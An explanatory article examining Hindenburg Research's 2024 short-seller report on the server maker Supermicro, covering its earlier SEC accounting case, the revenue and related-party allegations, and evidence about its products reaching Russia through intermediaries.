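# Hindenburg Research's August 2024 report on Supermicro

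## Supermicro, Hindenburg Research and the earlier accounting case

On 27 August 2024, Hindenburg Research published *Super Micro*, a report on the Californian server maker Supermicro. Hindenburg accused the company of manipulating its accounts, hiding some of its dealings with businesses run by the chief executive's brothers, and failing to keep its products out of Russia despite US export bans. It also argued that Supermicro's servers were often faulty and that large customers were switching to Dell. Before publishing, Hindenburg had bet that Supermicro's share price would fall, so it stood to gain if investors believed the report.

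Supermicro matters to AI because it builds servers around Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), on which most large AI models run. It adds memory, power supplies and cooling, and sells the servers singly or by the rack to customers such as data centre operators. Its largest customer in the year before the report was CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out GPUs and accounted for about 22% of Supermicro's revenue, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Hindenburg Research cites. Investors bought the shares largely to profit from demand for AI chips, so false sales figures would have misled them about that demand as well as about the company. Supermicro's exports also matter because the United States restricts the sale of advanced computing hardware to Russia and China, and chips often cross borders inside finished servers.

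Charles Liang, an electrical engineer, founded Supermicro in 1993 with his wife Sara Liu, an accountant, and Wally Liaw. It listed on the Nasdaq in 2007. By Hindenburg Research's figures, its market value rose from $2.2 billion at the end of 2021 to $35 billion in August 2024. It entered the S&P 500 in March 2024, which put its shares into funds that track the index. Sales had more than doubled in a year, but gross margin (the share of sales left after the cost of the goods) had dropped from above 15% in fiscal 2020–2023 to 11.2% in the quarter to June 2024. Quartz (2026) put revenue for the quarter to 31 March 2026 at $10.24 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier.

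### How an activist short seller earns money

A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. Someone who borrows 100 shares and sells them at $60 receives $6,000. If the price falls to $45, they buy the shares back for $4,500, return them to the lender and keep $1,500, less the borrowing fee. If the price rises to $90, they lose $3,000, and the potential loss is unlimited because there is no cap on how high a share price can go. An activist short seller also publishes the case against the company after taking the position, and a persuasive case can bring the price down by itself.

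Hindenburg, which Nathan Anderson founded in 2017, was already well known for its reports on the truck maker Nikola and the Indian conglomerate Adani. Near the top of the Supermicro report, it disclosed a short position in the company and called the text its opinion. In the disclaimer at the end, it told readers to assume that it "stands to realize significant gains" from a move in the price and that it might change its position at any time after publication. It also gave no warranty of accuracy and accepted no duty to update the report. Neither the disclosure nor the disclaimer gives the size of the position. That figure might have been useful to outsiders because, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Looking Under the Hood of Activist Fraud Campaigns*, restatements, class actions and delistings are more likely when short selling before publication is heavier. Anderson announced in January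 2025, less than five months after the Supermicro report, that he was closing the firm.

Calling a report "opinion" can help a short seller defend against a defamation suit by the target company. Brendel and Ryans (2021), in *Responding to Activist Short Sellers*, point out that short sellers have won such suits by showing that their analysis was accurate or an expression of opinion. A false statement of fact can also bring liability for securities fraud.

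Activist short sellers have mixed incentives to be accurate. An activist who plans to publish again needs investors to believe the next report, and so has reason to get this one right. But in the theoretical work that Brendel and Ryans draw on, the most profitable strategy still includes an occasional false report that relies on the activist's good reputation. The evidence on short sellers' actual conduct is more favorable. *Short Campaigns by Hedge Funds* (2026) links such campaigns to abnormal returns of about -7%, meaning that the shares fell further than would otherwise be expected, and offers no evidence that the public communication was manipulative.

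Brendel and Ryans tracked what happened to the targets of 351 reports that 25 repeat short sellers published on US-listed companies from 1996 to 2018. A quarter of the targets lost their stock exchange listing, 15% restated their accounts, and 6% faced an accounting enforcement action from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US-listed companies. The researchers recorded no severe outcome for 51%. Because short sellers pick companies that already look suspicious, the researchers also compared the targets with similar companies that no activist short seller had attacked. About 3% of targets lost their listing in the month of the report, compared with 1% to 2% a month among the matched companies, where enforcement was negligible. In 64% of the enforcement cases, the SEC took up issues that the short seller had raised.

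The study found associations, so it cannot show whether a short seller's report causes some of the trouble that follows it or whether the short seller and the SEC noticed the same warning signs. I'd also be wary of reading the percentages as odds for Supermicro.

 The median target was worth $531 million, a small fraction of Supermicro's value, and Hindenburg was not among the 25 short sellers.

The most common type of report in the sample, 84 of the 351, combined new evidence with every category of complaint (accounts, disclosure, business, management and fraud). Brendel and Ryans suggest that the company may have serious problems throughout, or that the short seller may be guarding against a defamation suit, since when a report makes many claims, only some need to be true for a reasonable defence. Hindenburg's report on Supermicro is similarly broad, so proof of one allegation in it lends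 only limited support to the others.

### The accounting case of 2017 to 2020

Hindenburg could cite an accounting scandal at Supermicro that a regulator had already documented. Fortune (2024) covered the report a day after it came out and discussed the new claims alongside the earlier case. One of those claims was that Supermicro had begun to rehire executives involved in the scandal within three months of settling with the SEC.

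The earlier case centered on revenue recognition, the accounting rules that determine the period in which a company may count a sale. Broadly, a company may count a sale once it has handed over what the customer ordered, on the agreed terms. Receiving an order or shipping the goods is often not enough.

In August 2017 Supermicro announced its results for the fiscal year ended in June, and a few weeks later it said that it could not file its audited annual report (Form 10-K) on time. Its audit committee began a review, and the company filed no annual or quarterly reports until May 2019. In November 2018 it decided that investors could no longer rely on its financial statements for fiscal 2015 to 2017, and it restated them in May 2019. Hindenburg dates the delisting to 2018. The SEC's *In the Matter of Charles Liang* (2020) is more exact, stating that trading was suspended in August 2018 and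 that the shares were formally delisted from March 2019 until they returned to Nasdaq in January 2020.

According to the SEC, Supermicro executives pressed staff to maximise revenue at the end of each quarter, and the company relied on salespeople to spot contract terms that affect revenue recognition without training them to do so. It also said that, near the end of a quarter, employees sent goods to a warehouse controlled by a third party, and Supermicro paid the storage fees until the goods went on to the customer. The company booked the revenue when the goods left its own building, which could move a sale into an earlier quarter.

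Suppose the order was worth $1 million and the customer took delivery on 10 July. If Supermicro sent the servers to the warehouse on 28 June, it counted the $1 million towards the fiscal year ending 30 June, though under the rules the revenue belonged to the next one. The sale was genuine, but the new quarter began $1 million short, and the easiest way to make up the shortfall was to do the same again in September.

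The SEC listed many ways in which Supermicro recorded revenue too early. Freight companies held goods at Supermicro's request until the customer was ready for them, and in a few instances the goods had not left Supermicro's warehouse. Staff shipped servers they knew were incomplete or wrongly assembled, booked sales before customers had exercised a contractual right to accept or reject the goods, and counted the full price of extended warranties on the day of sale instead of spreading it over the warranty's term. The company also used money set aside for joint marketing with customers to pay for storage, shipping, repairs and, according to the SEC's press release on the case (SEC, 2020), Christmas gifts, which kept those expenses out of the accounts.

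Sales to two customers account for most of the revenue at issue. One large customer's orders specified that a sale was complete only on delivery, but Supermicro booked more than $45 million of that customer's purchases on shipment. The other, a distributor that bought hundreds of millions of dollars of goods, was often months late in paying. The SEC held that Supermicro should have waited for the distributor's payments before recognizing the revenue; Supermicro booked more than $150 million too early. Hindenburg puts the total at more than $200 million over the three fiscal years.

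Hindenburg Research describes all this as essentially channel stuffing, which means shipping distributors or customers more than they need or ordered to raise the sales reported for a period. The term fits only loosely, because most of what the SEC found was the early booking of sales that customers had really ordered. Neither the order on Liang nor the press release contains the term. Early booking moves sales from the next quarter into the current one. Channel stuffing can be more serious because unwanted goods may be returned or sit unsold.

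In a settlement the SEC announced on 25 August 2020, Supermicro agreed to pay a $17.5 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The charges included violations of two antifraud provisions that require only negligence, so the SEC did not have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone. The SEC went further against Howard Hideshima, the former finance chief, finding that he had been on notice of the practices and had knowingly circumvented some of the company's accounting controls. He also settled without admitting or denying the findings, and paid $351,056 in all. The SEC's *In the Matter of Super Micro Computer, Inc* records that both sums went into a fund for investors who had lost money.

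The SEC did not charge Liang with misconduct, but he repaid $2,122,000 in profits from shares he had sold in the periods after the misstated results came out. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a chief executive to return such profits when misconduct forces a restatement, even if the misconduct was someone else's. Supermicro (2020) said that the settlement fully resolved the investigation and that its accounts needed no further correction.

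The earlier case is useful background for the 2024 allegations because it makes a return to quarter-end tricks easier to believe and shows which tricks to look for. But it is not evidence that Supermicro booked any sale early after fiscal 2017, so Hindenburg needed new material to show that.

### How Hindenburg gathered its evidence

Hindenburg Research says it investigated Supermicro for three months. It interviewed former employees, from factory workers to executives, along with competitors, distributors, resellers and customers. It also read court files and company filings, searched company registers in several countries and analysed more than 45,000 import and export records.

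Most of the people interviewed are unnamed, and readers have only the extracts that Hindenburg chose to print. Former staff can explain how a sales team worked, which company filings don't cover, and their accounts carry some weight when several people independently tell the same story. But they may bear a grudge or be repeating what others told them. A former sales director, talking about the years of the SEC case, described "dark" warehouses from which goods came back the next quarter, but began the story with "I heard". The account would be hearsay without the SEC's findings on third-party warehouses, which support part of it. Customers are better placed to speak about the servers they received. An employee of GMI Cloud, a company that rents out GPUs, said 45 out of 256 machines had problems. That is a serious complaint, but one buyer's experience can't establish a failure rate for Supermicro's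 products in general.

Hindenburg relied on a complaint filed in April 2024 by a former Supermicro manager, whose case was still open. A complaint shows that someone has made an accusation specific enough for the other side to answer, but not that the accusation is true. An SEC order is stronger evidence because it follows an investigation in which the agency can legally compel documents, although a settled order has not been through a trial either.

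Company registers are good evidence of who owns a business, who sits on its board and where its office is. They matter here because they can help identify related parties, which are people or companies with ties to a firm's management or owners close enough that their deals with the firm may not be at arm's length. A register can show that a brother of the chief executive owns a parts maker, but not whether Supermicro bought anything from it or at what price. The Taiwanese records also give the shareholdings of directors and supervisors only. To fill these gaps, Hindenburg used job advertisements, brochures, archived websites and LinkedIn profiles, which businesses and people write about themselves and which may be out of date or exaggerated. Supermicro's own annual reports are more reliable evidence of the dealings it disclosed.

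The trade records came from Tradesparq, a company that compiles customs data. The researchers searched for "Supermicro" and "Super Micro" as exporter, importer and brand name, and sorted the results. Such records can show that goods under that brand crossed a border, on what date and between which companies. They don't establish whether Supermicro sold the goods to the exporter or knew where they were going, because a server may pass through several resellers first. Hindenburg Research notes that Tradesparq has no access to some countries' databases, so totals may be too low, and that most entries describe the goods only vaguely. The values are those declared to customs, which may differ from what Supermicro was paid.

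## The accounting and related-party allegations

Hindenburg's claim that Supermicro resumed booking sales prematurely after 2020 rests mainly on a lawsuit by Bob Luong, who had run the company's global service team. Luong sued Supermicro and Charles Liang in federal court in April 2024, saying they had forced him out for objecting to how the company counted revenue. The other evidence comes from anonymous interviews with a salesperson and customers' employees.

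### Revenue after the SEC settlement

Hindenburg Research picks out three accounting claims in Luong's complaint. He alleges that in the quarter to December 2020 Supermicro recorded service revenue as hardware revenue, making its profit margins look higher. He also alleges that the company booked sales of equipment it could not yet deliver and install, and of products that were faulty or not ready to sell.

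The service claim concerns contracts that bundle servers with years of support. The seller has to split the price between the two and spread the service revenue over the support period, as the SEC said Supermicro should have done with its extended warranties. If a contract includes $90,000 for three years of support, the seller should record $30,000 of revenue a year. A seller that labels the $90,000 as hardware revenue records all of it in the quarter of delivery, when it has incurred almost none of the support costs, and so overstates that quarter's margin.

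Mislabelling of that kind would break the rules. So would booking sales of servers that Supermicro could not deliver, except in narrow cases where a customer asks the seller to hold the goods. Sales booked before installation are harder to judge from outside because the treatment depends on the contract. If the customer could use the servers without Supermicro's help, or hire someone else to install them, Supermicro may be able to record the sale on delivery. The treatment of faulty goods also depends on details that Hindenburg doesn't give. When a server breaks down in its first week, the sale normally stands and the seller sets money aside for warranty repairs. But if the seller knowingly ships something that falls short of the order, as the SEC found Supermicro staff had done in the earlier case, it cannot record the sale.

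Gerut reported in *Super Micro whistleblower doubles down on claim he was fired for complaining* (2024) that Luong also accuses Sara Liu, the wife of chief executive Liang, and her brother Edmond Liu of arranging for Compuware to pay later and on altered terms while Supermicro still booked the revenue early. Compuware is a distributor and supplier run by Liang's brother Bill. Late payment alone doesn't make a sale improper, but a sale is doubtful if the distributor has to pay only once it has resold the goods. Supermicro's sales to Compuware were $36.3 million in fiscal 2023, the year Luong went on leave, which limits how much revenue such a deal could have shifted then.

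Luong filed an internal complaint about the accounting in March 2022. Supermicro denies his allegations. It says that human resources received a complaint in July 2022 that he had bullied two subordinates, and that it put him on leave because he refused to take part in the inquiry. His lawyer told Gerut that Luong had only asked for the finance chief to sit in on the interview. Luong went on leave in October 2022 and lost his job in April 2023.

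The suit has survived so far, on procedural grounds. In November 2024 a judge sent Luong's claims under California law to arbitration and paused his federal claim, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Ex-Director Must Arbitrate State Employment Claims* (2024). Luong then dropped the state claims and went ahead under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which bars listed companies from punishing employees who report suspected securities violations. Supermicro and Liang asked the court to dismiss the case, chiefly because the federal agency that handles such complaints had never received Luong's, which his lawyers had faxed to a California state office. Judge Noël Wise held that Luong had filed on time and let the case continue, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss* (2025).

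She did not consider whether Supermicro had misbooked any revenue. A trial might not settle that question even if Luong won, because the Act protects an employee who reasonably believed that the company was breaking securities law, whether or not it was.

Luong said in his 2023 complaint that he raised his concerns about revenue with Kevin Bauer, then the finance chief, in December 2020 and January 2021, and that Bauer discussed them with Liang. Bauer resigned on 29 January 2021. A former sales director told Hindenburg that Supermicro had pushed Bauer out once the SEC case was over. The dates are consistent with that account, but Hindenburg offers no statement from Bauer and no document linking his departure to Luong's concerns.

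A former salesperson described to Hindenburg a practice that might have inflated a quarter's sales. Under "massive pressure" from Liang every quarter, sales staff would ask the distributors Avnet and Tech Data to forecast an order of, say, 50 units, then ship only some of them. About 45 days later, the distributor would come up with a reason why the rest had fallen through. Supermicro broke accounting rules if it booked all 50 units or quietly agreed to take goods back. If it booked only what it shipped, and the distributor had to pay for the goods and keep them, the revenue was real, although it may have reduced the next quarter's sales. The salesperson said only "Accounting problem maybe" and didn't say which of these happened.

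Hindenburg also quotes an Avnet salesperson on the Supermicro inventory that built up there. The same person said Avnet had paid for it, which weakens Hindenburg's point, since a distributor that has paid for goods and can do what it likes with them looks like a genuine buyer.

The two customer accounts are about servers that arrived in poor condition near the end of a quarter. An employee of Genesis Cloud, a European company that rents out GPUs, said Supermicro shipped the company "pre-production" servers in June 2023, the last month of the fiscal year, and described them as the first production release. The servers were built around Intel's Gaudi AI chips and came with only basic firmware. If Genesis had ordered finished machines and Supermicro knew these were unfinished, booking the sale in June would have been improper. The employee did not say what the contract specified, and a customer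 would not normally know when its supplier booked a sale.

Crusoe, another GPU cloud company, received an order containing 1,000 GPUs in March 2024, and an employee said about 40% of the cards failed. The cards worked after Crusoe's staff opened every server, removed the cards, cleaned them and put them back, which suggests careless assembly or rough handling in transit. The failures are a fair complaint about quality, but on their own they are not evidence of false accounting.

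None of these accounts includes an invoice, a contract or a dollar amount, so even if they are all true, they don't show how much revenue Supermicro might have misstated after 2020.

### The rehired executives

The SEC charged only one of the four returning executives, the former finance chief Howard Hideshima. According to his LinkedIn profile, which Hindenburg cites, he became a consultant in May 2023 to Ablecom, a supplier run by Liang's brother Steve. It later emerged that Supermicro had also signed a consulting agreement with him directly. Gerut reports that the board's special committee counted that agreement among the company's "lapses" and that Supermicro has ended it.

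The other three worked in sales. Luong's lawsuit links them to the earlier misconduct, and former executives told Hindenburg that two of them, Wally Liaw and Salim Fedel, had been involved in it. The SEC did not charge any of the three.

Liaw, the co-founder, ran worldwide sales until he resigned in January 2018. Supermicro's *Form 10-K* (2025), its annual report for the year to June 2025, says he left after an audit committee investigation, as part of a reorganisation of the sales department meant to fix weaknesses in the company's financial controls. He came back as a consultant in May 2021, became a full-time senior vice president in August 2022 and rejoined the board in December 2023. He left the board again after Supermicro announced an indictment over exports in March 2026.

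Fedel, a former vice president of sales, left in March 2018 and returned in October 2020 as vice president of business development. The evidence on Phidias Chou, another former head of worldwide sales, is weaker. A Taiwanese university's report on a meeting he attended with Liang in April 2024 called Chou Supermicro's "deputy CEO", while another article about the meeting called him a consultant.

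Hiring these four men broke no accounting rule, but it is relevant to how seriously Supermicro took its promised reforms, especially in Liaw's case, because the company had linked his departure to repairing its controls. A former salesperson's remark that "almost all of them are back" goes well beyond what Hindenburg could document. Hindenburg identified these four and used LinkedIn and ZoomInfo profiles to show that six more people, all named in Luong's suit, still worked at Supermicro.

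### Ablecom and Compuware

Supermicro has long disclosed that it buys parts from two Taiwanese companies run by Charles Liang's brothers. Steve Liang heads Ablecom, which made about 92% of Supermicro's server cases in 2023. Bill Liang heads Compuware, which makes power supplies and circuit boards. Compuware also distributes Supermicro's products in Taiwan, China and Australia. Charles Liang and Sara Liu own 10.5% of Ablecom and none of Compuware. A sibling of Liaw's holds shares in both.

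Hindenburg Research put Supermicro's payments to the two suppliers at $983 million over three years, about 7% of its cost of sales. Supermicro's product purchases from them rose from $385 million in fiscal 2023 to $650 million in fiscal 2025.

Hindenburg calls the relationship "oddly circular" because Supermicro supplies parts to the brothers' companies and buys them back assembled. Contract manufacturing often works this way, and it need not inflate sales. Supermicro sells Compuware most of the components for its motherboards, then buys back the finished boards for the price of those components plus a fee that covers the work and other costs. If the components cost $80 and the fee is $12, Supermicro pays $92 for the board. The company says it records no revenue on the $80. Outsiders can't check whether the fee is fair.

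If the brothers charge Supermicro too little, its margins look better than they are because their private companies bear some of its costs. If they charge too much, the family profits at shareholders' expense. Hindenburg raises both possibilities. A former sales director told it that the arrangement was "free money" for the suppliers, and another said that staff could not buy cases from American manufacturers even when they desperately needed them. Supermicro warns in its filings that it may bargain less hard with the brothers' companies than it would with unrelated suppliers.

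As a hypothetical example, if Supermicro had revenue of 100 and a gross margin of 15, its goods would cost it 85, of which about 6 would go to the two suppliers. If their prices were 10% below the market, the same parts would have cost about 6.7 elsewhere, so the discount would raise the reported margin by about 0.7 points, from a true margin of about 14.3. If they charged 10% above the market, the reported margin would be about half a point too low.

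A distortion of that size would matter to investors, particularly now that margins are thinner (Supermicro reported 10.8% for fiscal 2026). But it could not have hidden a collapse in margins, because the suppliers would have had to charge about 40% below the market price to conceal a four-point fall.

Hindenburg had no price data, so it did not show that the suppliers charged too much or too little. It acknowledged that investors could not tell whether the rates were competitive, since neither supplier publishes its accounts.

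Hindenburg's report cites trade records showing that 99.8% of Ablecom's traceable exports to the United States from January 2020 to June 2024, and 99.7% of Compuware's, went to Supermicro. The Ablecom figure is by weight, because the records contained few monetary values. A former Ablecom engineer put Supermicro's share of the company's revenue at about 90% and said that Charles Liang hosted a monthly operations meeting with both suppliers. Supermicro says that it accounts for most of Ablecom's sales. These figures are good evidence that the suppliers depend on Supermicro, and dependence makes favours easier to arrange, but the figures don't show what anyone paid.

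The engineer's account also raises the question of whether Supermicro controls the two suppliers. US accounting standards can require a company to include another business in its accounts, even one it owns no shares in, if it directs that business's main activities and stands to absorb much of its gains or losses. Supermicro says that it owns no stock in either supplier and guarantees none of their debts, and that its exposure is limited to orders it can't cancel, which came to about $149 million in June 2025. A monthly meeting is not enough evidence to reject Supermicro's position.

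Hindenburg suspected that Ablecom had also developed some of the liquid cooling technology that Supermicro advertises as its competitive advantage. Ablecom had registered two water-cooling patents and a related design between 2022 and 2024, and a former employee wrote on LinkedIn that Supermicro had shown Ablecom's cooling products at a 2022 conference. This suggests that Ablecom did some of the development, but it doesn't show how much of Supermicro's current technology came from Ablecom.

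Charles Liang, who has the most influence over what Supermicro pays Ablecom, is also in debt to the wife of Steve Liang, who runs Ablecom. According to the annual report, he borrowed about $12.9 million from her in October 2018, when banks called in loans he had secured with his Supermicro shares. By June 2025 he owed her about $16.8 million.

### The alleged undisclosed related parties

Hindenburg also accused Supermicro of leaving related parties out of its filings altogether. Two sets of rules decide whether it should have named them.

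Item 404(a) of the SEC's Regulation S-K covers transactions above $120,000 in which the company took part and a "related person" had a direct or indirect material interest. Related persons include directors, executive officers, holders of more than 5% of the shares, and their immediate families, so Liang's brothers qualify. An interest generally doesn't count if it comes only from a seat on the other company's board, or from related persons together owning less than 10% of it. ASC 850, the accounting standard on related parties, requires a company to describe material dealings with them in the notes to its accounts. The standard also covers businesses over which the company has significant influence, which accountants normally presume once it holds 20% of the votes.

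Both rules mainly cover transactions. If a brother of the chief executive makes server parts, Supermicro generally has nothing to report until it does business with him.

Hindenburg's strongest evidence concerns Leadtek, a listed Taiwanese maker of graphics cards and workstations. Ablecom and Compuware bought about 30% of it in late 2023, and Steve and Bill Liang took two of its seven board seats. A Leadtek spokesman confirmed to Hindenburg that the company built products with Supermicro motherboards.

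Hindenburg was right about the relationship but early in calling it undisclosed, because Supermicro's latest annual report at the time, filed in August 2023, predated the investment. In the report filed in August 2025, Supermicro disclosed that it had sold Leadtek $1.4 million of servers in fiscal 2024 and $0.7 million in fiscal 2025, and had bought $2.1 million and $0.5 million of graphics cards from it in those years. Supermicro argued that Item 404(a) had not required disclosure before the investment because no related person had a material interest in its dealings with Leadtek until then. That reading seems sound, and the amounts are very small next to Supermicro's purchases from Ablecom and Compuware.

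James Liang, the youngest brother, owns 85.7% of Aeon Lighting Technology and 99% of Aeon Biotech, according to Taiwanese company records. Any sizeable deal with either company would clearly fall under Item 404(a), the SEC's rule on disclosing related-party transactions. Hindenburg found job advertisements that located both companies at the site Supermicro shares with Ablecom, and a brochure in which Aeon Lighting displayed a Supermicro-branded case. A former sales director said that Aeon was a supplier, and a 2024 interview similarly described all three brothers as suppliers, but Hindenburg found no purchases by Supermicro from either Aeon company.

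Supermicro now names Aeon Lighting, but as a customer. It reported about $0.1 million of sales to the company through a systems integrator in fiscal 2024, close to the threshold for disclosure, and no sales or purchases in fiscal 2025. It doesn't mention Aeon Biotech among its related-party dealings. This is hard to reconcile with the former director's account for those years, unless the parts came through another company or the director was recalling an earlier period.

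Bill Liang is chairman of Ablestnet Computer in Taiwan and owns 17% of it. He is also a director and shareholder of a similarly named company in Hong Kong. Ablestnet works from the same building as Compuware, and a Chinese distributor advertised Ablestnet servers with cases identical to Supermicro's, once using the same stock photograph. Ablestnet therefore probably sold Supermicro hardware or close copies of it. But the hardware could have come from Compuware, an authorised distributor in Taiwan and China, and Hindenburg did not show a direct sale by Supermicro. The August 2025 report doesn't list Ablestnet among Supermicro's related-party dealings.

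The allegation about Lambda, an American company that sells AI computers and rents out GPUs, does not involve any member of the Liang family. Supermicro took part in Lambda's $320 million funding round in February 2024. Lambda's chief operating officer confirmed this but did not give the size of the stake. Lambda also bought Supermicro's servers, and in June 2024 it agreed to take data centre space that Supermicro was leasing, under a deal reportedly worth $600 million.

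A minority investment in a customer does not by itself make the customer a related party. Item 404(a) covers the interests of insiders and large shareholders, and Hindenburg showed none in Lambda. Under ASC 850, Lambda would be a related party if Supermicro had significant influence over it. A small stake would not normally give Supermicro that influence, but a small stake with a board seat can. For example, Supermicro bought about 11% of the battery company Ampera in June 2025, took one of its three board seats and now reports it as a related party. Hindenburg did not show that Supermicro had a seat or similar rights at Lambda. In its August 2025 report, Supermicro listed the Lambda data centre contract as an exhibit but did not describe Lambda as a related party.

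Investors might still want to know about the stake in Lambda, because a company that invests in a customer may be paying for some of its own sales. Accounting rules can require the company to subtract from revenue any amount it pays a customer beyond the value of what it gets in return. Hindenburg had no evidence that this happened at Lambda.

### Supermicro's controls over disclosure

Supermicro's August 2025 report lists material weaknesses in its internal control over financial reporting, including a failure to ensure "the timely identification and disclosure of new related party transactions". The admission lends some weight to Hindenburg's broader complaint, since a company with this weakness could miss a deal with a relative's business even if nobody meant to hide it. The admission doesn't identify a deal that Supermicro missed, and management maintained that the accounts were fairly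 stated despite the weakness.

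## The allegations about Russia, China and export controls

Hindenburg also accused Supermicro of letting its products reach buyers that US export controls should have blocked. These rules set which goods may go to which countries and customers, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces them. Supermicro had been in trouble over exports before, as it had over its accounts.

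### The Iran case

In September 2006 Supermicro pleaded guilty to a felony charge of knowingly exporting controlled goods without a licence. It admitted selling 300 motherboards to Super Net, a company in Dubai, between December 2001 and January 2002, knowing they would go on to Iran. Super Net paid $27,600 for them and the court fined Supermicro $150,000, according to the US Attorney's announcement, published by LawFuel as *One of First Convictions in Country for Exporting National Security Items*.

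Supermicro also paid BIS $125,400 to settle civil claims over other shipments to Iran, as Burns reported in *Supermicro Pays the Price for Illegal Exports to Iran* (2006). It paid a third penalty, of $179,327, to the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs US sanctions. According to Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China*, BIS described six shipments through the United Arab Emirates between 2001 and 2003 and said that Supermicro's senior director of strategic sales knew of the embargo or had reason to know.

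Charles Liang told the New York Times in 2008 that "we were a new company and didn't know every regulation", though Supermicro was eight years old when it sold the motherboards. It set up a new export control programme in February 2004. The government monitored its exports from then on and had found no further violations by the time of the plea.

A small case from two decades earlier is weak evidence of what Supermicro did after 2022, but it means the company had first-hand experience of transshipment, or shipping goods through a third country, which can hide their final destination.

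### Supermicro products in Russia

After Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the United States required a licence to send Russia most kinds of computer equipment and generally refused to grant one. The rules apply to whoever holds the goods, so a Turkish reseller that sends a controlled server to Russia breaks them too. Supermicro would generally also be liable for a reseller's shipment only if it knew, or had reason to know, where the server was going.

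Supermicro said it had halted sales to Russia and had recorded no revenue there since the day before the invasion of Ukraine. The trade data are consistent with that. Hindenburg Research accepts that the company "appears to have ceased direct exports", and its wartime figures count Supermicro products that other companies shipped. But the report's headings refer to "Super Micro exports to Russia", which reads as though Supermicro shipped the goods itself.

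The report's headline claim is that exports of Supermicro products to Russia tripled after the invasion of Ukraine. Tradesparq's customs records show $60.7 million of these exports between January 2020 and 23 February 2022, and about $210 million between the invasion and the end of June 2024. The second period is slightly longer, but the monthly average also roughly tripled, from about $2.4 million to $7.4 million.

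Hindenburg says that exports to Russia in 2023, at $126.6 million, were 9.6 times those of 2021. This is inconsistent with the 2021 total of at least $15.15 million given in its own footnote, which makes the rise about 8.4-fold at most. If $15.15 million is close to the full total, 2021 was also an unusually low starting point that makes the growth look larger, because the remaining $45 million or so of pre-war exports fell in 2020 and the first eight weeks of 2022.

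These sums are declared customs values. Hindenburg suggests that the revenue for Supermicro or its intermediaries may have been several times higher because sanctions have raised prices in Russia, but most of the markup would go to the intermediaries. If Supermicro sold a server to a distributor for $10,000 and a Turkish company later declared it at $18,000 on the way to Russia, the record would show $18,000, but Supermicro's revenue would still be $10,000. An importer might also declare too little. The total could also omit goods that entered Russia through a country such as Kazakhstan, where recorded exports of Supermicro products to the country rose by 565% in 2022.

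When the records name a chip, it is usually an older Intel or AMD processor, so they are not evidence that Russia was getting Nvidia-based AI servers from Supermicro's resellers. Ordinary servers can still be useful to an army, and about 63% of the wartime exports by value fell under a customs code on a US list of goods that Russia seeks for its weapons. That code covers data-processing units in general, so a match does not prove that any particular server had a military use.

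Hindenburg counted at least 46 companies that had handled Supermicro products bound for Russia and were on US sanctions lists or watchlists by August 2024. Of these, 28 were exporters and 18 were importers. OFAC had sanctioned 34, which bars Americans from dealing with them. The other 12 were on BIS watchlists such as the Entity List, which names organisations that may not receive controlled US goods without a licence.

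Only nine of the 46 companies, three exporters and six importers, handled Supermicro goods after the government had listed them, so the total is weaker evidence of a screening failure than it seems. Checking the other 37 names against the lists at the time of shipment would have turned up nothing. Hindenburg replies that the shipments already breached the wartime controls, whoever handled them. That is a fair point against the shippers, but it doesn't establish that Supermicro sold to them. Most of the value also came from one Turkish company, which accounts for $32.1 million of the $44.5 million that the 28 exporters shipped.

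Hindenburg's better argument is that Supermicro should have noticed the pattern. BIS had warned manufacturers to watch for new customers in transshipment countries and for jumps in orders, and most of the exporters in the data had never shipped Supermicro goods to Russia before the war. Supermicro's published export policy promised "red flag screening", but as of August 2024 the company had not updated it since 2020, and its list of sanctioned or high-scrutiny countries included neither Russia nor China. The outdated policy may not reflect what compliance staff did. The customs records also don't show how many of the new exporters bought directly from Supermicro, which affects how much its staff could have seen.

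### Niagara Computers

The strongest case concerns Niagara Computers, a Moscow distributor whose Supermicro certificates go back to 1999. It received $46.3 million of Supermicro products between mid-2022 and December 2023, which was 22% of the wartime total and more than any other importer in the data.

Supermicro shipped to Niagara directly until the day Russia invaded Ukraine. In July 2022 a Californian company called Business Development International took over the shipments, and it sent Niagara more than $5.8 million of equipment in about seven months. The Californian company's chief executive, Dmitri Garanov, was also Niagara's chairman and majority owner. Hindenburg matched the name in American and Russian records, and the Californian company's finance chief, Mariya Zevelyov, confirmed by phone that he was the same man. When asked about the exports to Russia, she said she was "not aware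 what he was doing".

Three Turkish companies then took over the shipments to Niagara. Koc Gemicilik, incorporated six weeks before the invasion of Ukraine, sent Niagara $32.1 million worth of Supermicro products between March and December 2023. The other two, founded within two months of the invasion, sent a combined $8.3 million worth. OFAC sanctioned Koc in June 2024 for smuggling restricted goods to Russia, six months after its last recorded shipment to Niagara.

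This is good evidence that Niagara kept receiving Supermicro equipment through a chain of intermediaries, one of which Niagara's chairman ran. Hindenburg goes further and says it believes Supermicro "continued to knowingly supply" the company. That would require Supermicro to have sold the goods to the intermediaries, or to someone it had reason to think was supplying them, but the customs records don't identify the seller at that stage.

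There are some grounds to suspect the Californian company. Its office was less than two miles from Supermicro's headquarters, though the address appears to be a co-working space. Zevelyov had also been finance chief of Viatech, a Supermicro distributor that boasted of its "almost insanely intimate" relationship with the manufacturer. If Supermicro sold servers to a company run by the owner of its old Russian distributor a few months after the ban, it should have asked where they were going. Hindenburg did not produce an invoice from Supermicro to Business Development International, which would have been strong evidence of such a sale.

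The evidence is thinner on the Turkish companies, which handled about 87% of the goods. Hindenburg argues that even basic checks would have exposed them as new businesses with almost no online presence. But these companies may have bought the goods from other resellers, so Hindenburg does not show that Supermicro was in a position to check them.

The report also describes a case with a clearer link to Supermicro, involving Beiliande, a distributor with operations in Shenzhen and Hong Kong. Beiliande sent about $10.25 million of Supermicro products to Russia between November 2022 and November 2023. Its largest Russian customer, Asilan, advertised clients under US sanctions. Supermicro's website listed Beiliande as an authorised partner in August 2024. A manufacturer has more control over an authorised partner than over an unknown reseller, so this suggests poor supervision even if nobody at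 Supermicro knew of the shipments. But the website is an unreliable guide to current partners, since in August 2024 it still listed Viatech, which had applied to wind itself up some 20 months earlier.

No public finding by BIS, OFAC or a court has confirmed that Supermicro broke the controls on Russia.

### The Fiberhome joint venture

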